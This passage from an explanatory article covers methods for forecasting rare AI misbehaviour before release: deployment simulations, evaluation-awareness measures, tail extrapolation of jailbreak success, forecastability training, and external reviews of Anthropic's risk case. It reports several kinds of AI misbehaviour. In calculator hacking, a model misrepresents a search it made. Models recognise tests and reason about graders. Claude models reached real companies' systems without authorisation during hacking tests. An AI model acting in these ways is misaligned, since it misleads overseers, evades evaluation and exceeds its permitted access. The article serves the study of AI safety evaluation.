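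The formal test of the first hypothesis had a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It tended to do better where behaviour had changed. It missed by a smaller factor than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Schurz's meta-inductivist would combine the two forecasts, weighting each by its record, but three releases are too few to tell us much about the right weights.

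The timing of the registered forecasts also matters for judging what OpenAI could have known before release. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. The table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation had no real advantage.

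| Version of the forecasts | Against previous rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the last figure should not count as confirming their second hypothesis. The only forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either rival. The study doesn't establish that forecasts made in advance have an advantage, though with so few categories, a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

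### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test?

The worst miss was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation once GPT-5.4 was in use, in which it continued conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. They could then make two comparisons:

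- **Simulated against real replies, with GPT-5.4's own conversations in both cases.** The conversations come from the right distribution, so any difference must come from the test environment.
- **Simulated replies to GPT-5.4's conversations against simulated replies to GPT-5.2's.** The model and the environment are the same, so any difference must come from changes in the conversations.

The largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since addressed this. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the change helps, especially as the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancel.

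This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a test environment but can't stop users from changing. Users' habits do drift, however. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from updates OpenAI made to the models' instructions, so it is hard to say how much users contributed. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

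The environment is much harder to reproduce when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, networks and earlier actions. Researchers also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it could cause the damage they are trying to forecast. Instead, they had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

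The researchers tested this on coding work by OpenAI's employees, drawn from about 120,000 recorded sessions. A judge built on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra materials, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all of them. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as they went, so a different or more capable judge might still identify the simulation.

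### Whether the model could tell

Williams and colleagues also used three measures to test how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. In the first, a separate copy of the model read a whole transcript and classified it as coming from an evaluation or not. In the second, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. In the third, a monitor checked the reasoning for metagaming, which means reasoning about graders and oversight.

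| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as an evaluation | 98.9% or more | 5.38% |
| Model mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This is a large improvement over tests that models almost always recognise. The classifier often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. It also misclassified some real conversations as evaluations, often because users were testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

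This comparison did not test one clue that might reveal a simulation, because GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had itself taken part in. In a real forecast, the new model reads its predecessor's replies presented as its own, and a model that knows its own style might notice the difference. Realistic chat also can't remove the difference between a safe test and a dangerous deployment, because a simulated command must not do real harm.

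### What a clean sample can rule out

Simulation can estimate rates only for behaviour that turns up in the sample. Earlier, 10,000 clean conversations gave a limit of about 3 failures in 10,000 at 95% confidence. For n clean, independent replies, the same calculation gives a limit p:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a rate of 0.003% therefore takes about 100,000 clean replies from the right distribution. To rule out one failure in ten million, developers would need 30 million. A model that answers a billion queries a day could fail 30,000 times a day at a rate of 0.003%, which may be tolerable for rude replies but not for help with a biological weapon.

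The bound also assumes that the graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, developers need twice as many replies to establish the same bound. Deception is especially hard to grade, since it often shows only in the model's written reasoning. Graders can catch such cases only as long as that reasoning continues to reveal the model's intentions.

Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit could miss new kinds of misbehaviour, but would notice any that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even if there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

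The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misalignment, as the third hypothesis predicted. That conclusion assumes the audit would have noticed one, and there is little evidence for this. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in these four releases. Their audit found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but they already knew it was there, and it was fairly common.

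Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers could find rarer failures by oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting for the oversampling with importance weighting. Researchers would still need old conversations that resemble the ones in which the failure occurs.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison gas has some small chance of complying if someone sends the same request again and again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to predict failures that have not yet happened:

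1. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.
2. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot them against how rare such high scores are in the test.
4. They draw a straight line through these ten points and extend it to the rarity that matters in deployment.

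If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, the line is

$$\log\frac1n=a\,\psi_n+b .$$

Suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing instructions for the gas, and that one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Looking at queries ten times rarer cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further factor of ten cuts the remaining exponent by a third again. One query in 10,000 should then have at least about a 0.2% chance, and one in 100,000 at least about a 1.7% chance. A tester who saw 1,000 refusals could predict that the most effective of 100,000 similar queries would work about once in 60 tries.

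Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low about a third of the time. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the most provocative of many thousands of system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Those forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model would do as an agent.

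These accuracies apply when test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. The line also depends on only ten points, so a slightly different test set can produce a noticeably different forecast.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Tail forecasts can also fail when the distribution stays the same. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

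One cause is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment. The test then contains no near misses of that kind, and a line through the other near misses carries no information about it. A better forecasting formula can't solve this problem, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. They demonstrated the idea with a game in which a language model must keep a password secret:

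1. They split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set.
2. They used the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the highest leak probabilities in the deployment set from the test set alone.
3. They adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared error of the forecast, and repeated the process with new splits.

A model trained to be forecastable could meet that objective by becoming reliably dangerous. In an early version of the experiment, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. With this restriction, forecastability training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Training the model only to leak less cut the error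 by a factor of less than 6. In a second setting, where an agent crosses a grid with traps, forecastability training cut the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for success did about as well.

They also tested a shift in the type of prompt. When the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the others, the untrained model's forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training improved the forecast by a factor of 58.7, almost the same as without the shift, though from a much worse starting point. But the training used samples of the deployment prompts, and developers who had those samples could also have tested the model on them directly.

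Developers also cannot assume that a small shift in distribution will have a small effect on the worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be extremely close by standard distance measures and still produce highest risk scores that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The risk score for language models covered only the first word or word-piece of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in the reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in one group of models by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model in none.

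### Familiar users and unfamiliar powers

Deployment simulation works best when similar users bring similar requests to a new model, but it tolerates some drift. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Outside researchers can therefore make rough forecasts without access to a company's records.

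The method is weaker where users respond to the new model itself. People give harder tasks to a more capable model, and attackers look for whatever works against its defences, but old conversations contain attacks people devised against its predecessor. Simulating only the next reply also leaves out how the user would have answered it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but the conversations they used were presumably mostly ordinary ones rather than determined attacks.

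New abilities are a more serious problem for forecasts based on earlier conversations. If a model gains the ability to make payments, none of those conversations can include a payment it should have refused. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such jumps in what a model can do.

Accidents can also give a model powers that nobody planned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

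Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million. But three of the four came to light in a scan of about 141,000 hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate roughly 2,500 times higher. A forecast based on the larger collection would have been accurate for transcripts in general but far too low for the setting where the harm occurred.

Higher stakes pose the same problem, because no past user has given a chat assistant control of a power grid. Developers can invent scenarios for situations that have no record, but invented scenarios predicted behaviour poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations taken together.

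### What an outside reviewer made of the evidence

Developers need other arguments for claims about catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on eight claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier Claude models. Norton would ask whether successive models are similar enough to support that inference.

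Anthropic lists some ways the argument could fail. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Misalignment that depends on context, such as being "honest until C", may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples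 that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's argument using only the internal version of its report, and did not run new tests on its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

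METR and Anthropic could agree on the conclusion because inability is a different kind of evidence from good conduct. If a model can't carry out a long attack on a well-defended network, it won't do so for any user or under any prompt, whether or not it thinks someone is watching. Most of the changes in conditions that make forecasts of conduct unreliable therefore don't affect this prediction. Developers need only good measurements of what the model can do, including with new tools, and some assurance that it isn't hiding its abilities.

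But an argument from inability no longer holds once models gain the ability in question. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that such arguments would fail over the next year. Nearly two years later, METR still relied on one for catastrophic misalignment, so the prediction was too early there. Models may not be far from gaining the relevant abilities, however. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities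 were also getting harder to measure. If that continues, developers will have to rely more on evidence about how their models tend to behave, which is the part of Anthropic's case that METR found least convincing.
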